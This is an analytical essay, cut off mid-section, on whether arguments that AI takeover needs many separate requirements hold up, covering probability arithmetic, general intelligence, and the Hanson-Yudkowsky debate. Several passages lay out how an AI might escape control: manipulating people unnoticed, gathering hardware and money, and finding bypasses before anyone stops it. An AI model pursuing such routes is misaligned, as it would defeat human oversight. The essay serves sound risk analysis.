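# Is General Intelligence One Tool or Many Requirements? The Dispute over Conjunctive Arguments

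## What the dispute is about

A conjunctive argument is an argument that an outcome is unlikely because several requirements must all be met for it to happen. Sceptics of large claims about artificial intelligence (AI) often use such arguments. They take a prediction, for instance that an AI system will rapidly make itself more intelligent and escape human control, and list what the system would need in order to do this. Some then estimate a probability for each item and multiply the probabilities to get a small number.

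Alexander Kruel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, gave a typical list of requirements. To improve itself very fast, an AI would need a great deal of computing hardware and other resources. To get those quickly, it would need either advanced nanotechnology or the ability to manipulate people into supplying them without its creators noticing. Critics make the same kind of argument against hopeful predictions. Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* compares scientific discovery to a chain, "only as strong as its weakest link", and suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system able to do most or all of the cognitive work that people can do) might speed up early medical research but still be held up at later stages.

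One of two common replies, the universal-tool view, is that general intelligence supplies or obtains whatever else the task requires, so it is a mistake to count the items on the list as separate requirements. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones the agent was not built for. The reference entry *General intelligence* illustrates it with bees, which are born able to build hives, and beavers, which are born able to build dams. A human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. If an AI had an ability like that, it could already persuade people, raise funds and do engineering, or it could learn to.

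The other reply objects to the form of the argument rather than to its individual items. Anyone can divide almost any event, including one that did happen, into many stages and make it look improbable by multiplying the stages' probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

### Two different questions

People often make the two replies together, but they address different questions. One is whether the listed items are separate and necessary, which concerns AI and the world. The other is whether their probabilities can be multiplied if they are, which concerns probability and how well people handle it. Someone can reject the list without objecting to the multiplication, or accept every item and still distrust the numbers.

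Whether an item is necessary is a different question from whether it is separate. Nanotechnology may not be necessary, since an AI might get its hardware some other way. (Kruel anticipated the suggestion that it would use something nobody has thought of yet, and answered, "But what, magic?") Anyone who doubts that nanotechnology is necessary should replace it with a broader item, "some way of getting hardware", and ask how probable that is. Skill at manipulating people is more plausibly necessary, at least for an AI that depends on human help, but it may not be separate, because an AI clever enough to redesign itself may well be clever enough to persuade. In that case the item stays on the list but lowers the probability of the prediction very little once the other items are assumed. A critic can show that an item is unnecessary by pointing to another way round it, but showing that it is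 not separate takes evidence that one ability brings the other along.

The word "fallacy" tends to blur the difference between multiplying probabilities incorrectly and listing the wrong requirements. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's idea, includes both kinds of error. Failing to treat the probabilities as conditional is a mistake in the multiplication, while failing to notice that there may be more than one way to reach a stage is a mistake about what belongs on the list.

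### Requirements, routes and the chain rule

The counterpart of a conjunctive argument is a disjunctive one, an argument that an outcome is likely because any one of several routes would bring it about. The names come from logic, where "A and B" is a conjunction and "A or B" is a disjunction. Kruel illustrated the difference in a companion post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011), with a shopper named Mary. She will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty, or in need of a new coffee machine, which are routes to a purchase. The requirements, all of which she must meet, are that she has money, has some need, and finds the shop open.

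Kruel gave no figures, but suppose that on a given day there is a 60% chance that Mary needs something, a 70% chance that she has money on her, and an 80% chance that the shop is open when she gets there. Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%.

Whether 34% is right depends on something the three figures leave out. P(B|A), read "the probability of B given A", is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. It is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A): out of all the cases where A holds, the share where B holds as well. Rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Now treat "A and B" as a single event, bring in a third event C, and take the same step again. The result is the chain rule:

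P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The chain rule is a theorem that holds for any number of events, in any order, whether or not they are related. When the events are independent, meaning that learning about some of them doesn't change the probability of the others, the rule simplifies to P(A) × P(B) × P(C). The 34% figure came from this simplified version.

Mary's requirements are probably not independent. She tends to take her purse when she needs something, so the probability that she has money, given a need, might be 90%. (If it is 40% on other days, the overall figure is still 70%.) She may also check the opening hours before she sets out, so that the shop is open 95% of the time when she has both a need and money. The chain rule then gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 51%. Multiplying the overall figures of 60%, 70% and 80% gives a result about a third too low, even though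 each figure is correct.

Requirements like these, which tend to hold or fail together, are positively correlated. Meeting one requirement can also make another less likely. Suppose that Mary is no more likely to have money when she needs something, but that she mostly runs out of food on Sundays, when the shop is usually shut. If this lowers the last factor, the chance that the shop is open, to 60%, the answer is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%. Kruel's list may contain such a pair, since an AI that amassed resources very fast would seem less likely to escape notice.

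The short version can be far off, because the three overall figures alone are compatible with any answer from 10% to 60%. The answer cannot exceed 60%, because a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. It cannot fall below 10%, because the three ways to fail have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, which would cover only 90% of the days even if they never overlapped. Where the answer falls between those limits depends on how the requirements are related.

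If the requirements are necessary, one can always multiply their probabilities, provided each is conditional on the requirements before it. Whether people can estimate such probabilities well remains open. The product is a ceiling on the probability of the outcome, since Mary can have a need, money and an open shop and still buy nothing. But this ceiling is valid only if every requirement is necessary. If the shop gives credit, Mary can buy without money, and a calculation that treats money as necessary will come out too low, however carefully someone did the conditioning.

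### Why the framing settles nothing

Routes combine differently from requirements because only one of them has to occur. Suppose Mary's need can come from hunger (40%), thirst (30%) or a broken coffee machine (5%), and that these are independent. The probability that none occurs is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 40%, so the probability of at least one is about 60%, the figure for need used above. But if Mary is thirsty only on days when she is also hungry, thirst adds nothing, and the probability of some need falls to 43%. Ignoring a positive correlation therefore overstates the probability that at least one route occurs and understates the probability that all the requirements on a list are met.

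The example also contains both structures, since several routes lead to a need, and that need is one of three requirements. Kruel used this to argue that extra routes matter little while a hidden requirement remains doubtful. This is arithmetically correct, because no number of reasons to go shopping can raise the overall probability above the probability that the shop is open. One commenter objected that the two framings are a false dichotomy. Any statement built from "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten as a set of routes, each with its own requirements, or as a set of requirements, each with its own routes.

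*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe, in which six conditions must all be true, with Nate Soares's, in which any of several conditions is enough. The entry describes both kinds of model as simplifications, since a catastrophe might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that AI outperforming humans in science is the disjunctive event, because speed, mathematical skill or sheer quantity of hardware might each be enough. On that view, the sceptic's reassuring prediction is the conjunctive one, since it requires AI to reach roughly human ability and stay there long enough for people to adapt. An objection to a conjunctive prediction therefore has to rest on its particular conditions and their conditional probabilities, not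 just on the fact that it is conjunctive.

### The jar of jelly beans

The short version can fail badly, as a standard example shows. A jar holds 100 jelly beans, which are equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue. What is the probability that all 100 are blue?

Any single bean, considered alone, has a 1/3 probability of being blue, and the probability that all hundred are blue is also 1/3. The first bean is blue with probability 1/3, and given that it is blue, each of the others is blue with probability 1, so the chain rule gives 1/3 × 1 × 1 and so on. Multiplying 1/3 by itself a hundred times gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is practically zero. The only mistake in that calculation is using the probability that a bean is blue when the rule requires the probability that it is blue given the beans already drawn.

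If a machine had instead filled the jar by picking each bean's colour at random, the tiny number would be correct. The dispute about AI is largely about which jar is the better model. A sceptic who multiplies the requirements' unconditional probabilities is assuming that they resemble the random jar. On the universal-tool view, they resemble the one-colour jar, because a single fact, whether the system has enough general intelligence, decides nearly all of them together.

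If someone is unsure which jar it is and gives the two even odds, the probability of 100 blue beans is half of 1/3 plus half of almost nothing, or about 1/6. For six beans, which is closer to the length of the lists people write, the probability is 1 in 729 if the jar is the random one, but still about 1/6 at even odds. Justifying a very small product therefore takes both a list of doubtful items and considerable confidence that no common cause ties them together.

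Even perfect correlation, though, raises the answer only to 1/3, so the jar supports the universal-tool view less than it may seem to. Someone who holds that view still has to estimate how likely the first bean is to be blue, that is, how likely anyone is to build a system with general intelligence of the necessary strength. Correlation among the remaining items doesn't affect that probability.

### Two Swiss army knives

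People on the universal-tool side sometimes compare general intelligence to a Swiss army knife. DWealth News' *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, for example, likens AGI to "a gigantic Swiss Army knife where every tool was a high-quality tool". A speaker in the Canadian parliamentary record kept by openparliament.ca (2023) made the same point by saying that intelligence "may be the most general purpose tool ever". It is unclear who first compared AI to a Swiss army knife.

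In psychology, the knife had an established meaning that was nearly the opposite of the one AI writers give it. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind as a product of natural selection, used it for a mind made up of many special-purpose devices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* credits the comparison to Steven Pinker in 1994 and contrasts it with an all-purpose problem solver. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argued for such a mind on the grounds that different problems call for different mechanisms. Their critics chose the human hand as a rival image for general ability, which is roughly what AI writers mean by the knife. Scientific American's *Human cognition is more than a legacy of our Paleolithic past* describes the hand as "a single all-purpose implement that can poke, prod, pull and push".

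Both uses of the comparison fit a Swiss army knife. A buyer gets the corkscrew and the scissors together, so for the owner the tools are perfectly correlated, but the manufacturer had to make each one. The question of separateness can also be put as whether achieving AGI is more like buying the knife or making it.

### A short chronology

The dispute over conjunctions in AI forecasts is at least two decades old. In May 2006, Yudkowsky posted a draft passage about the conjunction fallacy to a mailing list on the technological future. The fallacy is the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, answered that forecasters who offer clusters of contributing trends, or loosely connected lines of argument, are often not conjoining probabilities, in which case they are not committing the fallacy.

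In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI could improve itself suddenly and overtake everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Kruel's posts appeared in 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to the institute, where much of the vocabulary of requirements and routes was already in use. The label "multiple-stage fallacy" was in use by March 2016, when Jeff Kaufman replied to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky mentioned that he had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", a phrase Loosemore had used against him ten years before.

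## The case that general intelligence supplies what it needs

The universal-tool view gets most of its support from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and human brains are roughly three times as large, yet only humans have learned surgery, accounting and spaceflight. Yudkowsky's account of general intelligence starts from this gap. He supposes that some set of factors in human brains, absent from chimpanzee brains, adds up to general intelligence, but he doesn't claim to know what they are.

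### One difference, many abilities

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics or category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), even though natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at either. Human brains evolved to solve other problems, and the same abilities happened to work for all the sciences. Bees and beavers, by contrast, each evolved to do one kind of building. If each science had needed its own adaptation, one might expect to find a species that could do chemistry but not geometry.

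Yudkowsky counts IQ test results as minor evidence for general intelligence. They show that people who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, but they describe differences among humans, all of whom have the ability he wants to explain. He says someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air, not whether a single "Fly-Q" factor explains why some pigeons turn faster than others. The differences between species are much larger, and the one species that can land probes on Mars can also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

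Yudkowsky infers that very different tasks must share a lot of underlying mental work, and that people tend to underestimate how much. In an example he admits is hugely oversimplified, an ancient Greek would see little in common between captaining a ship and working in a smithy, because knowing about ships doesn't help with anvils. Someone who knew about the brain might notice that both trades depend on long sequences of practised actions and on correcting movements as they happen. A species that improved at those two things would get better at both trades. Similarly, persuasion and chip design may look unrelated when listed separately but still draw on much the same abilities.

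How much two abilities share is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky illustrates the extremes with two deliberately silly positions. One is that an AI could learn to drive blue cars and still be unable to drive red ones. The other is that nobody could write a program to play noughts and crosses without making it capable of everything a human can do. Most real pairs of abilities fall in between. Yudkowsky says some people seriously hold that an AI could be a superb engineer but not very good at understanding human psychology, which is close to the pair of abilities on Kruel's list.

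A weakness of the species comparison is that humans differ from chimpanzees in more than intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection to Bostrom's argument that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. In the discussion below the guide, one participant asked why the credit should go to general intelligence rather than to improvements in storing and passing on knowledge. Another pointed out that humans of 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. A third answered that those early humans had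 already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

I think the objection about culture weakens the argument less for AI than for humans, because a system that learns from human writing starts with much of what culture has accumulated. But the objection suggests that human achievements show what general intelligence can do with a large population and a long time to build up knowledge, not what it can do by itself.

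### Universality as a threshold

Yudkowsky treats generality as a matter of degree. Human intelligence applies much more widely than a chimpanzee's, and an AI's might apply more widely still. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. Its author shares much of the outlook of Yudkowsky, Soares and the researcher John Wentworth, but warns that all three disagree with parts of the post's framing.

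The argument is modeled on Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Even very simple sets of rules can be Turing-complete, but some systems fall just short, and no amount of extra time makes up the difference. The post uses this as proof that an important capability can be all-or-nothing, and argues that general intelligence is all-or-nothing too.

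The author argued that people can form a model of any mathematical object and compress a complicated model into a simpler one, as when they treat a mass of traders as "a market". On this view, if mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can in principle understand anything in it, with pen and paper to help when working memory runs out. In the comments, the author added that a general mind also needs a planning method that can use any model it builds, and identified general intelligence with that method.

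If this is right, a mind that has passed the threshold can eventually learn any kind of task. It would use the same ability to learn persuasion and nanotechnology.

The analogy proves less than this, though. As one commenter objected, computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and combining them with planning programs did not produce anything like human ability. The argument therefore depends mostly on the planning method, and Turing-completeness doesn't show that the planning method is all-or-nothing. Another commenter suggested a model that combines gradual improvement with a threshold. As r rises steadily, the sum a + ar + ar² and so on grows by larger and larger amounts, from 2a when r is 0.5 to 10a when r is 0.9, and becomes infinite when r reaches 1.

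The post also accepts that a newly general mind might be weak. *Homo sapiens* had brains of modern size for thousands of years before anyone built a city. If there is a threshold and a mind passes it, we would know what that mind can eventually learn, but not how soon it will learn it.

### Having it, getting it or doing without it

People who say that general intelligence "supplies" what a task requires may be making any of three claims, which I will call possession, acquisition and bypass. The claims differ a good deal in strength and in the evidence they need.

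Possession is the claim that the AI already has each ability on the list. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI partly by whether the system can do tasks "out of the box" or can learn to do them, and possession requires the first. Of the three claims, possession is the easiest to test and probably the hardest to defend. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere. It also argues that failing at seemingly obvious tasks does not by itself show that an AI lacks outstanding general intelligence, so a sceptic can't refute the universal-tool view just by listing such failures.

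Acquisition is the claim that the AI can learn, build or buy whatever it lacks. Its best-known statement is *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that imagines how a sceptic might have judged early humans. They had no claws, armour or venom. They would have needed steel to cut stone, but their bodies did not produce it, and their fingers were much too big to manipulate DNA. Their descendants now cut stone with steel and manipulate DNA. The essay replies to the remark that intelligence is no match for a gun by saying that people talk "as if guns had grown on trees". It answers the question of where an AI would get money by pointing out that humans had none until they invented it.

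In Bostrom's version of acquisition, an AI needs only a few abilities at the start. One that was very good at AI research, for example, might build its own social skills. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide in the same series, explains his distinction between direct and indirect reach. Forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because they suit different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes two ways this might work in practice, as answers to the worry that a generalist might perform pitifully beside a specialist. The generalist could connect specialist systems in a network, or it could be very good at writing a program for each task. Both answers, it adds, rest on further assumptions.

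Bypass is the claim that the AI can reach its goal without the missing item. *Real is rich* illustrates this with a chess game between real people. A player who can't find the best move might annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, switch the pieces when nobody is looking, or get what winning was supposed to achieve in some entirely different way. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to people, if it has too many possible strategies for them to search and they can't easily prove from what they know about it that a goal is unreachable. The scale runs from noughts and crosses as a pure game to the real world.

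Bypass explains why the two sides can see different structures in the same story. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* quotes an observer, Jack Rabuck, on a long interview in which Yudkowsky discussed human extinction. Rabuck thought the interviewer saw the disaster as a chain that would fail if any link broke, whereas Yudkowsky saw many paths to the same outcome. If there are many paths, refuting one link rules out only the path it belongs to.

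### From n requirements to one

Let G be the event that someone builds an AI with general intelligence, and let R be the event that all n requirements on a sceptic's list hold. Then

P(R) = P(G) × P(R|G) + P(not G) × P(R|not G)

If an AI without general intelligence has almost no chance of meeting the whole list, the last term is close to zero. On the universal-tool view, P(R|G) is close to 1. Together these give P(R) ≈ P(G), so the n requirements reduce to one, general intelligence.

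Suppose a sceptic lists five requirements and gives each an overall probability of 40%. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives about a 1% chance that all five are met. If one of the requirements is general intelligence and it guarantees the other four, the chance is 40%.

P(R|G) is the probability of the whole list, however, so it can be well below 1 even when each item is likely. If each of ten further requirements has a 95% chance, given general intelligence and the requirements before it, the chance of all ten is about 60%, and the 40% falls to 24%. For all ten to hold with 95% probability, each would need a chance of about 99.5%.

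Possession raises P(R|G) to 1 by including the abilities in the definition of G, which can be misleading. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone builds an AI that learns well across many subjects, and a 50% chance that such an AI would have all the listed abilities from the start. If "general intelligence" means learning well across many subjects and having all those abilities, the list has only one item, but the probability of that item is 20%. The definition moves the doubt from P(R|G) to P(G) without reducing it. Possession also doesn't address requirements that are not abilities, such as a supply of electricity.

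With acquisition, each requirement stays on the list but becomes "the AI can get this". A strong learner is likely to get many of them, so they are positively correlated. With bypass, each requirement becomes "this or some substitute". If ten substitutes are independent and each has a 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same thing, the chance may be no better than 20%. In the chess example, bribing the referees takes money and switching the pieces takes hands, and a program that can only print moves on a screen starts with neither.

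The definition of a rich domain supports the claim that nobody can rule out a substitute, but not the stronger claim that one probably exists. *Real is rich* says readers should, for practical purposes, give at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence with complicated options has strategies people can't foresee. That is enough to make it unwise to confidently call a substitute impossible, but it does not put P(R|G) near 1.

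### The hash that no mind can reverse

Yudkowsky concedes that no mind can do everything. His example is a strong hash function, a procedure that turns any string of characters into a code and is, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. A programmer could choose a long random string, compute its code, and write a tiny program that prints the string when given the code. The program would then produce an answer that no general mind small enough to fit inside the universe could find by reasoning.

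Yudkowsky argues that humans can learn far more kinds of things than chimpanzees can. Others hold that there are only different agents that solve different problems, and that the breadth of human ability needs no special explanation. He thinks this is a fallacy, because a problem that neither humans nor chimpanzees can solve doesn't narrow the gap between them.

I agree with Yudkowsky about the fallacy, but the concession that generality doesn't guarantee every ability still matters for the arithmetic. Someone has to check whether each requirement is more like driving a red car or reversing a hash. Most of the abilities sceptics list, such as persuading people or designing machines, are plainly closer to driving the car, because humans already have them to some degree. Finding a secret password is closer to reversing the hash, though Yudkowsky mentions that one could inspect the little program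 directly or trick it into giving up the string. Both methods bypass the hash, so they work only if the task was to learn the string rather than to reverse the hash.

### From "can learn" to "will have in time"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the universality argument in a public dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had called general intelligence an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He called human brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines, but granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent.

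Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answer that human memory, time and attention are finite, and that under those limits people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They are right, but nobody will ever need to solve most possible problems, and a sceptic's whole list may lie inside the sliver. Their own proposal is also closer to the idea of acquiring abilities as needed than their title suggests. They want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important, and they would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks. LeCun similarly says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training. Both sides therefore care about learning but disagree about how much finite limits matter.

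They matter a great deal for a forecast. Even if the AI could learn any skill given enough time, it may not have enough time to learn every skill it needs. A bright student can learn surgery, but not in a day. Learning one skill may also leave less time for another. If two skills take two years each and the AI has three years, it can learn either one, but not both unless it can learn them at the same time. It could perhaps do that by copying itself and sharing memories, which Bostrom lists among the advantages of digital minds, but the copies would need hardware.

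Hardware may in turn be one of the things the AI is trying to get. An AI might need money to buy computers, and need those computers to become good enough to earn money. It may get stuck or grow quickly, depending on what it starts with. Early humans started with almost nothing and eventually reached the Moon, but it took them a very long time and no stronger species was trying to stop them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* treats it as a separate premise that far greater intelligence would make power and resources more available to AI systems than to people.

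So acquisition shortens the list but does not reduce it to one item. Suppose, for illustration, that P(G) is 40%, and that there is a 98% chance that everything required is learnable in principle, a 70% chance that the necessary data and equipment are within reach, and a 60% chance that the AI finishes before anyone stops it, each conditional on what comes before. The product is about 16%, far above the 1% from five independent items but well below 40%.

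### Whether "intelligence" names one thing

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander argues that ordinary concepts, including intelligence, are "bundles of useful correlations". He is answering the charge that reducing the list of requirements to general intelligence treats intelligence as a mysterious substance that an AI has more or less of. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on. Nobody lists all of these because they nearly always go together. The word "strength" is useful even though there may be no clear answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler because he beats the toddler at arithmetic, riddles and reading, though asking whether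 he was cleverer than Beethoven may be pointless.

Alexander also argues from engineering. For years, he says, critics treated belief in intelligence like a belief that cars are made of horsepower, so that nobody need bother with pistons or spark plugs. Then OpenAI trained large networks on a great deal of data and got systems that used language well without building in the insights of linguists. OpenAI did not have to make each tool in the Swiss army knife separately, though it still had to pay for the computing power and the data.

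This is a good defence of the concept, but abilities can be correlated without P(R|G) being close to 1. Alexander notes that verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, nearly as closely as the grip strengths of a person's two hands. If the two scores jointly follow a bell curve, a student in the top half for maths has about a 76% chance of being in the top half for verbal, but for the top 1% the equivalent chance is only about 28%. The lower figure matters because lists of requirements for an AI takeover tend to include extreme abilities. Alexander does not claim more than his argument supports. He expects a large enough network to be smarter than humans in many ways, perhaps not in every way, and says he has shown only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

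Yudkowsky and Soares took a similar position in 2025. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* They accept that gains in intelligence may not always bring more power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they deny that these limits will conveniently appear near the human level. They say that human intelligence has many limitations too, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees.

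This position is easier to defend than the claim that the AI would possess every listed ability, and it doesn't need P(R|G) to be close to 1 for every list a sceptic might write. An AI could lack several listed abilities and still be far ahead of people in the ones that decide the outcome. But under this position, Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss a requirement merely by saying that the AI would be generally intelligent. If the requirement is one of the bottlenecks they allow for, they need to show how the AI would get past it.

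## The case that many separate requirements remain

Sceptics can accept that general intelligence exists and still argue that an AI with it would lack much of what it needed. Their main arguments concern how minds are built, how competence accumulates, what mathematicians have proved about learning, and what an agent needs besides thought. These arguments bear differently on the claims that the AI already has each ability (possession), can get what it lacks (acquisition), or can manage without it (bypass).

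### Minds made of special-purpose parts

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two meanings of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, as a bat does with sonar. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to work out solutions to new problems. They grant that humans have both, but argue that much of the power of human thought comes from many dedicated programs, each evolved for one kind of problem, such as learning grammar, choosing food or finding the way home.

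One reason Cosmides and Tooby give is that different problems have different standards of success. If an engineer designed a model of a woman and gave it only the criteria for choosing food, it might pick a chocolate bar as a mate. Another reason is that solving a problem quickly takes prior knowledge of it. *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, a shorter statement of their case, calls this built-in knowledge a "crib sheet" and points out that a crib sheet for one subject can mislead in another. Knowing about beliefs and desires helps a child predict what people will do, but not what rocks will do.

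Without crib sheets, they argue, a general method runs into combinatorial explosion, where the possibilities multiply too fast to search. A planner with ten options at each of twelve steps has a trillion sequences to consider. If knowledge of the subject cuts the sensible options to two, only 4,096 remain. Formal logic applies to every subject because it contains nothing specific to any of them, so it can't narrow the options this way. AI researchers call a related difficulty the frame problem. A system that stores many facts has to work out which ones matter to an action without checking them all. Cosmides and Tooby describe a similar problem with local knowledge. Someone who learns that the mushrooms in one place are safe to eat also has to remember where that is true, because the mushrooms three miles away may be poisonous.

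The strongest form of this view is the massive modularity hypothesis. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) defines it as the claim that the mind consists largely or entirely of innate, special-purpose mechanisms, called modules, even in the parts that reason and plan. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had earlier limited modules to perception, language and the control of action. If every capable mind must be massively modular, an AI would need a module for each kind of ability on a sceptic's list, and someone would have to build each one.

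The best reply is Yudkowsky's point that people master subjects evolution never prepared them for. People cope with programming, where the explosion of possibilities is just as bad as in finding food, so a stock of mental programs for ancestral problems can't be the whole explanation. The brain may still have specialised parts, but they may specialise in a job rather than a subject. The heart is specialised for pumping blood, which helps with hunting, digging and everything else. Memory and the ability to form categories could similarly be specialised for jobs that help with many subjects.

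Cosmides and Tooby address improvisation with the example of !Kung San hunters who tip their arrows with poison from one local beetle species, which is toxic only as a larva. No module could have evolved for this practice. They tentatively suggest that the mind treats the situation as a new combination of familiar kinds of thing, such as animals, projectiles and prey, and that general methods of reasoning work well once specialised programs have narrowed the search. On this account, human intelligence is built out of many parts and is still general.

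Samuels offers a different explanation, which he calls the Library Model. The mind might have specialised bodies of knowledge without specialised machinery to use them, much as one computer can run a word processor and a game. He argues that Cosmides and Tooby's two main general arguments give no reason to prefer modules to this model. In Samuels's model the knowledge is innate, but an AI could get it from training. The need for specialised knowledge is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI already has a given ability, since it may not have been given the relevant knowledge, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could acquire that ability.

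### A mass of detail

Even if a single mechanism can learn every subject, each subject may take a lot of learning. Hanson's *Irreducible Detail* starts with fields whose best theories imply limits on prediction. Thermodynamics implies that learning the exact state of a physical system takes a lot of resources. Finance theory implies that few people can often predict the returns on a particular asset, because the ability would be worth so much. No general method seems to break all codes, so codebreakers have to know many specific things about codes and their weaknesses.

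Hanson then adds intelligence to the list, arguing that "the key to smarts is having many not-fully-general tools". He thinks brains and ordinary software both improve mainly by getting more and better modules, and that how the modules are organised matters much less. If he is right, there may be no powerful general theory of intelligence that would give its discoverer an overwhelming lead.

A commenter pointed out that Hanson's examples are of two types. Some systems have a fixed limit on how well anyone can predict them, while others change in response to being understood. The difference matters for a list of requirements because traders and codemakers react to a clever opponent, but human anatomy doesn't change in response to surgeons, so the details of surgery remain valid once learned.

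In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project looked like an ideal start for runaway self-improvement, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

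Hanson described the disagreement as one about architecture, meaning the most important and least modular features of a system, and content, meaning its many small parts. He imagined twenty insights into architecture, each doubling a system's effectiveness. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective, which he thought nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. He saw little sign of even that many insights in AI research. He admired Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake, and proposed testing a program by replacing its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc would be left with a little simple mathematics. Hanson answered that the same treatment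 would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

Later progress in AI fully supported neither man. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* summarises a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods which improve with more computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human expertise. Large language models follow that pattern, but they also needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected. A general training procedure can extract details from records, but where people learn the details only by practice, an AI has to find some way to practise too. Hanson's argument therefore bears more on how long it takes and how much it costs for an AI to acquire these details than on whether it can.

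Hanson's argument supports a narrower conclusion than a sceptic may want, because its main target was the idea that one AI project would leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't pull ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't pull ahead of humans. A thousand firms sharing small improvements could together meet every requirement on a list. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that human language and cultural evolution seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain. That fits his picture of gradual accumulation, but it fits Yudkowsky's view about as well, because those modest improvements had enormous effects.

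### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some sceptics think mathematicians have settled the matter. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two theorems about programs that learn from labelled examples. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the first in the 1990s. It shows that every learner's accuracy on examples it hasn't seen is 50% when averaged over all problems with two possible labels. The second shows that for every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly.

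A small example shows where the 50% comes from. Suppose there are five objects, each red or blue, and a learner has seen four of them. Of the 32 ways to colour five objects, only two agree with what the learner has seen, one with the fifth object red and one with it blue. If all 32 colourings count equally, any guess about the fifth object has an even chance of being right. The same holds with more objects, because for every colouring that makes a guess right, there is another that differs only in the guessed object and makes the guess wrong. A learner that expects patterns to continue therefore does no better than one that expects them to break.

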